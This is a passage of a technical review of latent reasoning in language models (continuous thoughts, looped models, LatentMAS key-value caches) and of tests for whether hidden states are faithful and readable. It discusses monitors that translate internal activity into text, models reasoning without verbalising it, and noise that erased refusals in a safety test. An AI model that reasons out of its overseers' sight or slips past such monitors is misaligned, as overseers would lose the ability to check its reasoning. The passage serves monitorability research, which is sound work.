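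Like RCoT, the procedure tests a piece of text by rebuilding what it came from, but it rebuilds the hidden state rather than the question. Suppose a hidden state wrongly contains 16-pound boxes. The first copy could describe it as "16-pound boxes", the second could rebuild it perfectly, and the faulty state would get the best possible score. A translator should describe even a faulty state accurately, so the error would come to light only if someone compared the description with the question.

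A comparison like that would need accurate descriptions, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A description could still be broadly right but get one number wrong, since a single number may have little effect on how well the second copy rebuilds the vector.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use a simpler method, the J++ lens, which is a linear map at each layer that shows which concepts the model represents there. In their tests, it detected the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

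Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, this translation is proving tractable, but Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools are increasingly needed even for models that write out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words.

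### Swapping thoughts between questions

A thought can be readable and still have no effect on the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* measures the effect with a mismatched-state test, which replaces a latent state with one from another question and checks whether the answer changes. The same test works for caches that one agent passes to another. The paper trains four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five continuous thoughts. It then gives them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and randomly swaps the reasoning between questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed, all in percent.

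| Model | Written: accuracy | Written: changed | Thoughts: accuracy | Thoughts: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Written reasoning from the wrong question greatly reduced accuracy, bringing two of the models down to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Continuous thoughts from the wrong question barely changed accuracy. They changed some answers, 17.9% of them for LLaMA 3 8B, but corrected about as many as they spoiled, which suggests that the original thoughts contained little that helped answer their own questions.

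The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of reasoning. A written solution to a multiple-choice question often names the chosen option, so a swap can give the model an answer to the wrong question. A large effect then shows only that the model copies a stated conclusion, not that it follows the steps. The 75.2% for LLaMA 2 7B also looks odd, since it is identical to the figure for Qwen and far above the one for LLaMA 3, a newer model, but the pattern in the other three rows doesn't depend on it.

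A second experiment tried to change a model's persona by editing its reasoning. Each edit was the smallest change to the hidden states that would shift the output of a classifier trained to detect a trait, in this case happiness. GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed the intended persona. Editing the written reasoning raised the success rate from 26% to 100% for LLaMA 3 8B and from 8% to 93.75% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Editing the continuous thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75% for LLaMA and from 7.5% to 9.5% for Qwen, and slightly lowered it for the other two models.

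This fits the swap result, but a cheerful tone isn't reasoning, and training on logic puzzles is unlikely to make the five thoughts control it. Written reasoning is also usually much longer than five tokens, so an edit can affect it in more places.

A more serious limitation of both experiments is that the models were trained on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about made-up categories, but the swaps were run on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge of real subjects. Nothing in the training taught the models to put facts about law or chemistry into their continuous thoughts. Before Coconut training, the models could already answer many MMLU questions, so the simplest strategy was to ignore the thoughts and answer directly. The swaps show that Coconut training on one narrow task doesn't produce thoughts that a model relies on elsewhere, but not that a model ignores its thoughts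 on the task it was trained for.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also transplanted thoughts between questions. This changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. The paper calls the result "plan transfer" because the transplants that had an effect tended to push the model towards the donor question's answer. That name seems generous given how few answers changed. Small edits designed to make the right answer more likely had larger effects, changing up to 24.1% of answers. These edits show that a vector in that position can influence the answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the thought the model originally computed does so.

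### Fewer thoughts, noisier thoughts

Other studies test models on the tasks they were trained on. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early and recorded how the answer changed. In one problem, Baldur draws 5 pails of water each morning and 6 each afternoon, and each pail holds 5 liters, so the correct answer is 55. The model answered 85 with no thoughts or one thought, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more.

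On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI typically needed half to two thirds of their thoughts before settling on a final answer. On ProsQA they needed almost none, whereas a model that wrote out its reasoning needed about 92% of its steps before it first reached its final answer. A model that gives the same answers without its thoughts can't be relying on a search within them, so, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, this result undermines the breadth-first search account, at least as an explanation of Coconut's high scores on these puzzles.

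Chen and colleagues found that later latent steps sometimes overturn a correct answer that the model had already reached. They trained a small predictor to estimate how much progress remains from how the latent states are changing, then used it to decide how many more steps to run. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 Coconut model from 71.7% to 78.9%. This is a working feedback loop, but it measures progress, and a model can progress steadily towards a wrong answer.

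Cui and colleagues tested the thoughts' influence by adding random noise to them just before the model wrote its answer. The noise was on average more than 100 times as large as the latent embeddings. Adding noise to written reasoning brought accuracy down to almost zero, but Coconut with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model still got around 20% of GSM8K problems right, compared with about 34% without noise. On ProsQA, only CoLaR lost much accuracy.

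If an answer stays the same under that much noise, it can't have depended much on the disturbed vector. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the model used the vector, since such an extreme input could disrupt the model whatever the vector contained. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a similar problem when they replaced all of CODI's thoughts on ProsQA. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, zeros changed 36.91% of answers, while average thoughts changed 0.39% and random noise of the usual size changed 1.40%. Thoughts from another question are a better replacement, because the model could have produced them.

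### How the effect of thoughts changes during training

Jin and colleagues also tested saved copies of their models from successive points in training. They took ProsQA puzzles and altered each one so that the other of its two possible answers became correct, using a search program to confirm the change. This worked for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. They then measured counterfactual responsiveness:

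$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr(\text{correct on the altered puzzle} \mid \text{correct on the original})$$

The equivalent test in the bridge problem would be to make each box weigh 20 pounds and see whether the answer changes from 83 to 62. A model that has learned to guess from superficial features of the question may well still answer 83.

For the GPT-2 versions with the best validation accuracy, responsiveness was 72.5% with written reasoning, 16.6% with Coconut, 3.8% with CODI and 0.3% for a model that answered directly. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original puzzles. Earlier in its training, over the stages with two and three continuous thoughts, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Late in training, it did well on altered puzzles only when the original answer was still correct. On 345 of the puzzles, it scored 96.8% after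 alterations that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after alterations that reversed it.

The thoughts' influence on the answers declined over the same period. Late in training, replacing all the thoughts with zeros, averages or noise rarely changed the GPT-2 models' answers on ProsQA. Swapping thoughts between a puzzle and its altered version, a changed-condition test, rarely changed the answers either.

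Jin and colleagues then trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one where the model chose between two answers and one where it had to produce the number itself. In the two-choice version, replacing the thoughts with noise had less and less effect as training went on, as on ProsQA. In the open-ended version, the effect grew and stayed high to the end. The same contrast appeared when they swapped in thoughts from other questions, so it wasn't an artefact of the noise.

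The answer format may explain this. With two options, a model can do well by learning which features of the question tend to go with the right one, whereas an open-ended problem has no short list of answers. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so its format, along with the unfamiliar subject matter, may have contributed to the weak effect in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. Jin and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the two versions used separately trained models and only one had added wrong answers. Their models were also small, with at most about a billion parameters.

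Coconut's accuracy does not reliably show whether its continuous thoughts influence its answer. It was more accurate than written reasoning on the two-choice problems, where its thoughts lost influence, and less accurate on the open-ended problems, where they gained influence.

### Training the thoughts more directly

Jin and colleagues traced the loss of responsiveness on ProsQA to the point at which continuous thoughts replace the last written steps. When they delayed the move to stage 3 by six epochs (passes through the training data), responsiveness held steady during the delay and then fell. They then trained each thought to predict the first token of the category that the deleted step had reached. This raised final responsiveness to 30%, compared with 10% under the standard curriculum, and also improved accuracy. The model was still far less responsive than one that wrote its reasoning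 out.

Cui and colleagues compared four methods and found that stronger supervision of the latent states made models less likely to bypass them, but also reduced the variety of candidates the states could hold. Training the thoughts to match words therefore makes them more influential and probably easier to read, but it still ties them to a written solution, which could itself contain a 16-pound box.

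## Looped models that receive the question again at every step

Coconut feeds a vector forward to the next position in the text. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times at each position before it produces a token. Each pass starts from the previous pass's hidden states, which are latent states, as continuous thoughts are. Some looped models also feed an encoding of the question into every pass, which seems like an easy way to keep the latent state tied to the question.

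### Two kinds of loop

In the simpler design, the question enters once:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{emb}(Q), \qquad s_{t+1} = R(s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the repeated block and $s_t$ contains the hidden states at all positions after $t$ passes. Once the first pass has run, the question exists only inside $s_t$. The other design supplies it every time, which researchers call input injection or recall:

$$e = P(Q), \qquad s_{t+1} = R(s_t, e)$$

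$P$ is a group of layers that runs once and encodes the question as $e$, which stays the same in every pass. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) call the two designs carry loops and re-read loops. Of the published models they studied, Ouro and LoopUS are carry loops, while Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae are re-read loops. The models in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) and *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) also receive $e$ at every pass.

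Re-read loops go back to small networks that solved mazes and other puzzles. These networks could solve harder puzzles by running for longer, but their answers often deteriorated after too many passes. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) gave the block a copy of the puzzle on every pass, which they compared to a person stopping to reread the question. They also changed the training so that the network learned to improve partial solutions. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could then solve mazes as large as 201 × 201.

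*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, so 32 passes give it an effective depth of 132 layers. The loop starts from random numbers, so all its information about the question comes from $e$. Geiping and colleagues compare supplying $e$ at every pass to gradient descent, which fits a model to data by repeated small corrections and needs the data at every step.

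*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for supplying the question at every step. It concerns fixed points, the states that another pass leaves unchanged. A loop that receives the question only at the start almost always has at most countably many fixed points. These don't depend on the question, so the question can only affect which one the loop reaches. As the state converges on a stable fixed point, the effect of small changes to the question shrinks exponentially. This matters less for Ouro, which normally stops after four passes and needn't converge.

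### An anchor without a check

A toy example shows what re-injection can and can't do. Suppose the state is a single number that should hold the weight of a box in the bridge problem, and the encoded question supplies $e = 15$. The update is

$$s_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

If the state starts at 16, it moves to 15.5, then 15.25, and continues towards 15. We can also write this update as $s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(e - s_t)$, which corrects the state in proportion to its error, much like the cruise control. Real models are far more complicated, but *Parcae* (2026) describes loops of this type as a weighted mix of the old state and $e$, plus a nonlinear part, so a re-read loop can correct some errors.

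But now suppose that training produced a block that adds a pound for the box itself:

$$s_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(e + 1)$$

This loop converges to 16 from any starting point, so it recovers from any disturbance to its state. Yet it always ends up with the wrong weight, even though it receives the correct one at every pass. Re-injection keeps the question available but doesn't test whether the state matches it. A trained block might learn to make that comparison internally, but the design doesn't require it to and produces no measure of mismatch that could trigger a correction. Bansal and colleagues write that recall makes it impossible to "forget" the problem, which is true of the copy in $e$, but the state can still misrepresent the problem.

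Re-injection also makes the state harder to check. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* that it reduces the need for the state to carry all the relevant information from the prompt. As with CODI, a check that looked only at $s_t$ might therefore reject a state that works, while a checker that also received $e$ could copy the conditions from $e$ instead of reading them from $s_t$.

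Huang and colleagues measured the effect of re-injection by training otherwise matched models with 730 million parameters, with and without it. In their main comparison, re-injection raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9% on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and from 28.7% to 34.2% on HumanEval+, which tests whether programs meet a written specification. But accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.5% on GSM8K and from 32.8% to 29.2% on MATH500, which has harder mathematics problems. They suggest that $e$ may keep drawing the state back towards the question when later steps should move away from it, but they didn't test this explanation. It would fit the bridge problem, whose last step no longer needs the truck's weight.

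They haven't yet repeated the training with different random seeds, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. Injection also doesn't always help. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) tried several forms of it, and average accuracy changed by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about as much as it varied between runs without injection.

### Recovery from noise

Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the latent states of eight looped models pass by pass. They measured whether the states settled, when the most likely next token stopped changing, how well each pass predicted the tokens of the prompt, and whether attention heads (the parts of a layer that determine which earlier positions the layer uses) changed their roles. They also tested how noise affected the loops.

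In the re-read loops, the state settled for 98–100% of tokens. In Ouro, it settled for 93–96% of tokens in the 2.6-billion-parameter version but only 10–19% in the 1.4-billion-parameter version. Huginn's accuracy in predicting prompt tokens rose from 45% after one pass to 62% after 16. The basic Ouro models did best after three or four passes and then got slightly worse.

None of these measurements compares the state with the conditions in the question. The closest is a test that puts the answer in the prompt and measures how much attention the last prompt token gives it. In the last layer of the loop, Huginn and Ouro-1.4B ended up giving the answer about twice the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Parcae and Rec-OLMo, which also receive the question at every pass, gave it no extra attention. The test covers only one layer, and $e$ can influence the state by other routes,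 but the result suggests that supplying information doesn't ensure that a model singles out the important part.

In the noise test, Olszowiec and colleagues added random numbers to the state at the start of the loop and compared the answers with the originals. The table shows the word overlap between the two, where 1 means identical text. Noise of 4× is four times as large as the state.

| Model | Question supplied | Passes in training | Overlap at 4× noise | Overlap at 50× noise |
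|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | once | 4 | 0.00 | not tested |
| LoopUS | once | up to 20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parcae | every pass | 8 on average | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Huginn | every pass | 32 on average | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rec-OLMo | every pass | 16 on average | 0.78 | 0.77 |

At 4× noise, the carry loops produced broken text or wrote fluently about something unrelated, such as mathematics or Python. Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia", because the noise erases the question from the only place that holds it. The wording of the re-read loops' answers changed, but they stayed on topic about as often as before.

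Smaller amounts of noise caused subtler errors. At 2× noise, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of requests in the safety tests, down from 73%. The researchers read 73 answers in which a refusal had disappeared. Only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 fluently answered a harmless version of it with one word swapped. This is the same kind of error as the 16-pound box.

The table's comparison between the two designs is uneven. The noise damages the question in a carry loop, where the question is the starting state, but a re-read loop starts from a random state that contains nothing about the question, and the noise doesn't affect $e$. Olszowiec and colleagues say the re-read loop's robustness is expected, and attribute it both to training from random starting states and to the intact copy of the question. Their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Adding noise to $e$, or to the state halfway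 through the loop, would be a harder test of a re-read loop.

Even that would test only whether the loop returns to its usual result. The toy loop that adds a pound would get a perfect score, because it returns to 16 no matter how much noise it receives.

### Reading Ouro's intermediate states

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro and examined whether its latent reasoning is faithful. Faithful here means that the reasoning is procedurally correct and causally affects the answer, so changing an intermediate state should change the answer. This is closer to "use" in the bridge example than to fidelity to the question.

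Zhu, Wang and colleagues say they can't test this directly by manipulating the latent process, so they read the model's provisional answer after each pass and checked whether it changed. They call this an "observational proxy". The task, which is often ambiguous, was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

Ouro's answer often changed between passes. On 1,000 pairs, its answers after the second and third passes agreed 551 times, and those after the second and fourth agreed only 361 times. Linear probes could predict a pass's answer from hidden states late in that pass, but not reliably from the state at the end of the previous pass. By contrast, a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

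These results are good evidence that later passes do more than repeat an answer already chosen. But a changed answer doesn't show which part of the earlier state influenced it, or whether the state preserved the question. A model could also change its answer because a later pass lost one of the question's conditions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues claim more than their proxy supports when they conclude that the loop provides a "causally faithful reasoning trace".

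*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) has since manipulated Ouro's states directly. It first tested whether a digit from the question is still present at the last token of the prompt. The test used sets of ten arithmetic questions that differ only in the last digit of one number. In the bridge problem, for example, the boxes would weigh 10 pounds in the first version, 11 in the second, and so on up to 19. Subtracting a set's average state from each of its ten states removes what the versions share and leaves the effect of the digit.

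With this method, a probe identified the digit 92–97% of the time across the states it tested in Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, which sees one question at a time, identified it 15–23% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Even with more than 5,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 36%. So a carry loop can preserve a number that an ordinary probe fails to find. This makes a single new question hard to check, because the more sensitive method needs all ten versions.

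Merin then tested whether Ouro uses an intermediate sum that it never writes down. Merin took the part of the state associated with the sum in one problem and used it to replace the same part in another. This changed the answer as predicted in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Merin does not conclude whether Ouro uses the sum, because the effect is small and the sum is hard to distinguish from other quantities in the state.

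### Predicting whether a trajectory will succeed

Another approach uses the whole sequence of states, the latent trajectory, to predict whether the answer will be right, without trying to read the state's content. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) did this for Huginn in *Latent Thinking Optimization*. They ran each training problem five times from different random starting states, labelled each trajectory by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a small classifier to predict the label.

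Its ROC-AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct trajectory above a randomly chosen incorrect one. This was close to a perfect 1.0 on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise trains probes on Ouro's early reasoning to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

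Latent Thinking Optimization uses these scores to choose between attempts. The model produces $N$ trajectories for a question, and the method repeatedly picks one at random and accepts it with probability

$$\phi_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the trajectory's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the $N$. With a very small $\beta$, the method almost always accepts the top-scoring trajectory. A larger $\beta$ gives the others more of a chance, which limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. For Llama 2, an ordinary model without a loop, the classifier reads the hidden states of successive layers.

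| Model and dataset | Single attempt | Majority vote | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| Huginn, SVAMP | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Huginn, MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, SVAMP | 52.1 | 61.2 | 79.1 |

Oddly, a nearly perfect classifier adds only two points on SVAMP. Perhaps it mainly separates problems that Huginn can solve from those it can't, which doesn't help to choose between attempts at the same problem. Huginn's attempts may also be too similar, since its training encourages it to reach the same result from any starting state. Majority voting doesn't help on SVAMP, which also suggests that the attempts are too similar. Llama's attempts probably vary more, which would give the classifier more to choose from.

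This method closes a loop, because a measurement changes which trajectory produces the answer, but it measures only how closely a trajectory resembles those that led to correct answers. Du, Dong and Ning found that successful trajectories tended to be more compact and to converge on consistent paths. A classifier trained on commonsense questions also improved Huginn's results in mathematics, so it must have learned something more general than whether a state contains the right numbers. If Huginn converged smoothly on 16-pound boxes, its trajectory might look normal.

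The training labels don't require the conditions to be right either. Suppose the model stores the weight of the truck and driver as 3,750 pounds instead of 3,755. It then computes 1,250 / 15, which is a little over 83, and correctly answers 83 boxes. The trajectory counts as a success even though it contains a false condition.

If we keep a trajectory from the bridge problem but change the question so that each box weighs 16 pounds, the classifier's score stays the same because the classifier receives only the trajectory. An input-anchored check should now detect a mismatch between the trajectory and the question.

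## LatentMAS: caches passed between agents and tested by swapping

LatentMAS divides a problem among several agents, which are copies of the same language model with different instructions. Each agent passes a latent state to the next as a key-value cache, whereas Coconut and the looped models compute and use a latent state within one run of one model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduced LatentMAS in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, and Yuan and colleagues use it as the open-loop baseline for ReLAT. Because the cache passes between agents, researchers can replace it before the next agent receives it and measure how much that agent depended on it.

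### How the cache reaches the next agent

In the sequential version of LatentMAS, a planner outlines a solution, a critic comments on the plan, a refiner improves it, and a solver writes the answer. A conventional system would pass text between them. In LatentMAS only the solver writes anything, and the others work like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and the question, along with any cache from earlier agents.
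2. It feeds its final hidden state back as the next input, as Coconut does, and repeats this for a set number of latent steps. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on three tasks peaked at around 40 to 80 steps.
3. The system copies the agent's keys and values at every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own.

Coconut trains its model to accept hidden states as inputs. LatentMAS uses existing models without further training, and these have only ever received token embeddings, so a raw hidden state is unfamiliar to them. Zou and colleagues therefore multiply each hidden state $h$ by a matrix before feeding it back. Leaving out a scaling factor, this is

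$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a = \arg\min_{W}\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}W - W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F^2 \approx (W_{\text{out}}^{\top}W_{\text{out}})^{-1}W_{\text{out}}^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$$

Every token has a row in $W_{\text{in}}$, which is its embedding, and a row in $W_{\text{out}}$, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. $W_a$ is the linear map that comes closest to turning each token's output row into its embedding. A hidden state near the output row for "15" becomes a vector near the embedding of "15", and a blend of "15" and "16" becomes a similar blend of their embeddings. The system computes $W_a$ once and reuses it at every step. Adding it raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks.

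If the planner's prompt takes up $t$ positions and it then runs $m$ latent steps, the cache it passes on is

$$C = \{(K^{(l)}, V^{(l)}) : l = 1,\dots,L\}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and each $K^{(l)}$ and $V^{(l)}$ has $t+m$ rows. The first $t$ rows come from the prompt, which contains the question. Later agents add rows of their own, and each agent's prompt repeats the question as text. In the bridge problem, the solver could therefore find the weight of a box in its own prompt, in the cached prompts of three earlier agents, and perhaps in their latent steps.

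*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, lists LatentMAS as one of nine cache-passing methods. Each lets the receiver continue as if it had processed the sender's context itself.

### Accuracy and cost

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The sequential version was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model and 2.8% more accurate than the same agents exchanging text. It used 70.8% fewer output tokens than the text-based agents and ran about four times as fast. The table gives some of the Qwen3-8B results, with accuracy in percent.

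| Benchmark | Single model | Text agents | LatentMAS | Tokens, text agents | Tokens, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 2,324 | 860 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 4,260 | 1,555 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 3,695 | 1,164 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 38,596 | 8,953 |

The token savings are large on every benchmark, but the accuracy gains over text are small and uneven. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so LatentMAS's lead there is one extra correct answer. The 2.8% seems to be a relative gain, because the sequential Qwen3 results average about 1.5 percentage points above text.

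None of this shows that the cache gives the solver useful information about the question. LatentMAS also changes the prompts and adds computation, and either could explain its lead over a single model. Zou and colleagues tried to isolate the cache's effect by having the agents reason in latent steps but pass on text. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 85.5% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 65.9% on MedQA. But these agents passed on only the last 128 tokens of text. As Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) point out in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, the ordinary text agents, which didn't have this limit, did much better, so the drop isn't good evidence against passing text.

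### A lossless copy of a wrong state

Zou and colleagues call the transfer between agents lossless. To support this, they prove that an agent produces the same output whether it reads an earlier agent's cache or processes that agent's outputs as input. The proof goes layer by layer. The same model computes the same keys and values from the same inputs, so reading them from the cache changes nothing at the first layer. That layer then passes the same inputs to the next, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Ordinary language models can reuse their caches while generating text for the same reason.

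The state, however, goes through two stages:

$$Q \;\longrightarrow\; C \;\longrightarrow\; \text{next agent}$$

The theorem covers only the second arrow, the transfer of $C$ from the planner to the critic, so it would hold even if the planner had read a different question. Fidelity depends on the first arrow, the planner's computation of $C$ from the question $Q$. If the planner's latent steps turn 15-pound boxes into 16-pound boxes, the critic receives the 16 intact.

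Zou and colleagues give an example in which the agents get a condition wrong. A room contains 5 red cars, 3 action figures and a doll. An action figure costs $5, the doll costs as much as 3 action figures, and a red car costs $4, but the question runs the last two statements together without a comma. The doll costs $15, so the toys cost $20 + $15 + $15 = $50 in total. LatentMAS answered $54 because the solver priced the doll at three action figures plus a red car.

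To trace such errors, Zou and colleagues had each agent also write a text response from the same prompt and cache. The refiner's text contained the wrong price, and the critic's text had already tied the doll's price to the red car. On 100 GSM8K problems, the intermediate text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

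Zou and colleagues consider this text a reliable probe of the latent reasoning, but it is a parallel response, not a translation of the latent steps, and a confusing question could mislead each separately. The solver may also have misread the sentence independently rather than inheriting the mistake. Either way, it made the mistake even though its own prompt included the question.

Yuan and colleagues are right to call the system open loop, even though it includes a critic. The critic's instructions are to evaluate the plan for the given question, but its verdict is another latent state, which nobody measures, and the refiner runs next whatever the verdict contains. The solver's instructions are to ignore any latent information that doesn't help, but they include no procedure for testing whether it does.

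### Replacing the cache

Cheng and colleagues applied a mismatched-state test to LatentMAS and two other released systems. They kept the receiving agent and its prompt the same and changed only the contents of the cache. Their main conditions were:

- **True:** the cache computed for this question.
- **Mismatched:** the cache of another question in the same batch of 20.
- **Zeroed:** a cache of the same size filled with zeros.
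- **Random:** random numbers with the same mean and spread as the true cache in each layer.

The quantity of interest is the pairing effect, $\tau$, which is accuracy with true caches minus accuracy with mismatched ones:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,Y_i(C_i) - Y_i(C_{\pi(i)})\,\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $C_i$ is the cache computed for question $i$. $Y_i(C)$ is 1 if the receiver answers question $i$ correctly when given cache $C$, and 0 otherwise. The permutation $\pi$ reassigns the caches so that no question keeps its own. Both conditions use the same set of caches, so $\tau$ measures only the benefit of giving the receiver the question's own cache, and can't be explained by the mismatched caches being malformed or unusual.

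Comparing the true cache with zeros would be less informative, because that difference has two parts:

$$\text{true} - \text{zeroed} = \underbrace{(\text{true} - \text{mismatched})}_{\tau} + (\text{mismatched} - \text{zeroed})$$

The second part is the effect of receiving any well-formed cache. If the solver did better on the bridge problem with a cache about Lana's nickels than with zeros, the improvement couldn't come from information about the bridge.

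### When only the sender knows the facts

A $\tau$ of zero could mean that the receiver doesn't need the cache or that the cache transmits nothing. To separate these possibilities, Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender sees four random pairings of a name with a signal word, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question about which of the four names goes with a given signal word. The strings are newly generated for each test, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

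With true caches, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. In a control condition, the sender saw pairings in the same format but unrelated to the question, and the receiver scored 23.4% to 25.2%, about chance. LatentMAS can therefore transmit facts accurately. Across five models from three families, $\tau$ ranged from about 61 to 91 points.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to about 11%, well below guessing, when it received mismatched caches. In 64% to 65% of cases, the receiver gave the correct answer to the question the cache came from, compared with 21% to 23% in the control condition. So when the receiver has no other source for the facts, it mostly follows the cache, even if the cache belongs to another question.

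Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the pairings written as short paragraphs. Mismatched caches, which held the wrong facts, reduced accuracy to between 5% and 6%, but about 98% of the answers still had the proper format. The wrong answers therefore looked normal, like the 77 boxes in the bridge problem. Zeroed or answer-irrelevant caches often produced visibly broken output, with only 18% to 26% of answers in the proper format.

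These tests don't show where in the cache the facts were. LatentMAS has a setting that discards the rows from earlier prompts and keeps only the newest latent steps. With this setting, accuracy fell to about 3.5% for both true and mismatched caches. The facts may have come from the cached prompt rather than the latent steps, but most answers also lost their format, so the setting may have broken the system. If the facts did come from the cached prompt, the tests show that one agent can read another's copy of the text, which is less impressive than reading its reasoning.

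### When the receiver can answer alone

On ordinary benchmarks, the sender and the receiver see the same question. Cheng and colleagues ran the same swaps on GSM8K, MedQA and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). They used one sender and one receiver, with 500 questions and five runs per condition. They also tested the receiver without a cache. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with $\tau$ in percentage points.

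| Model and benchmark | True | Mismatched | $\tau$ | Zeroed | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.76 | 89.24 | +1.52 | 92.00 | 92.36 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.28 | 88.08 | +0.20 | 95.76 | 95.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 | 92.96 | 93.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.60 | 96.96 | −0.36 | 96.24 | 96.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.20 | 74.80 | +0.40 | 60.52 | 64.20 |

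With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the receiver did as well with the cache of an unrelated problem as with the right one. The cache still affected its answers, because replacing it with random numbers cut accuracy to below 2% in every row of the table. With Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, both the right cache and an unrelated one lowered the receiver's accuracy by more than 7 points compared with no cache.

The MedQA results show that a zeroed cache is a poor control because it can exaggerate the evidence for useful reasoning in the true cache. Replacing the true cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.68 points, but replacing it with a cache from another patient's case lowered accuracy by only 0.40. Accuracy with no cache was 3.68 points higher than with zeros and 10.60 points lower than with the other patient's cache.

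Some of the 10.60 points came from the format of the answers. Without a cache, the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong, compared with 34 when the receiver had the true cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with the true one. This suggests that the cache mainly helped the receiver finish with a readable answer. It doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver's medical reasoning worse, since the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

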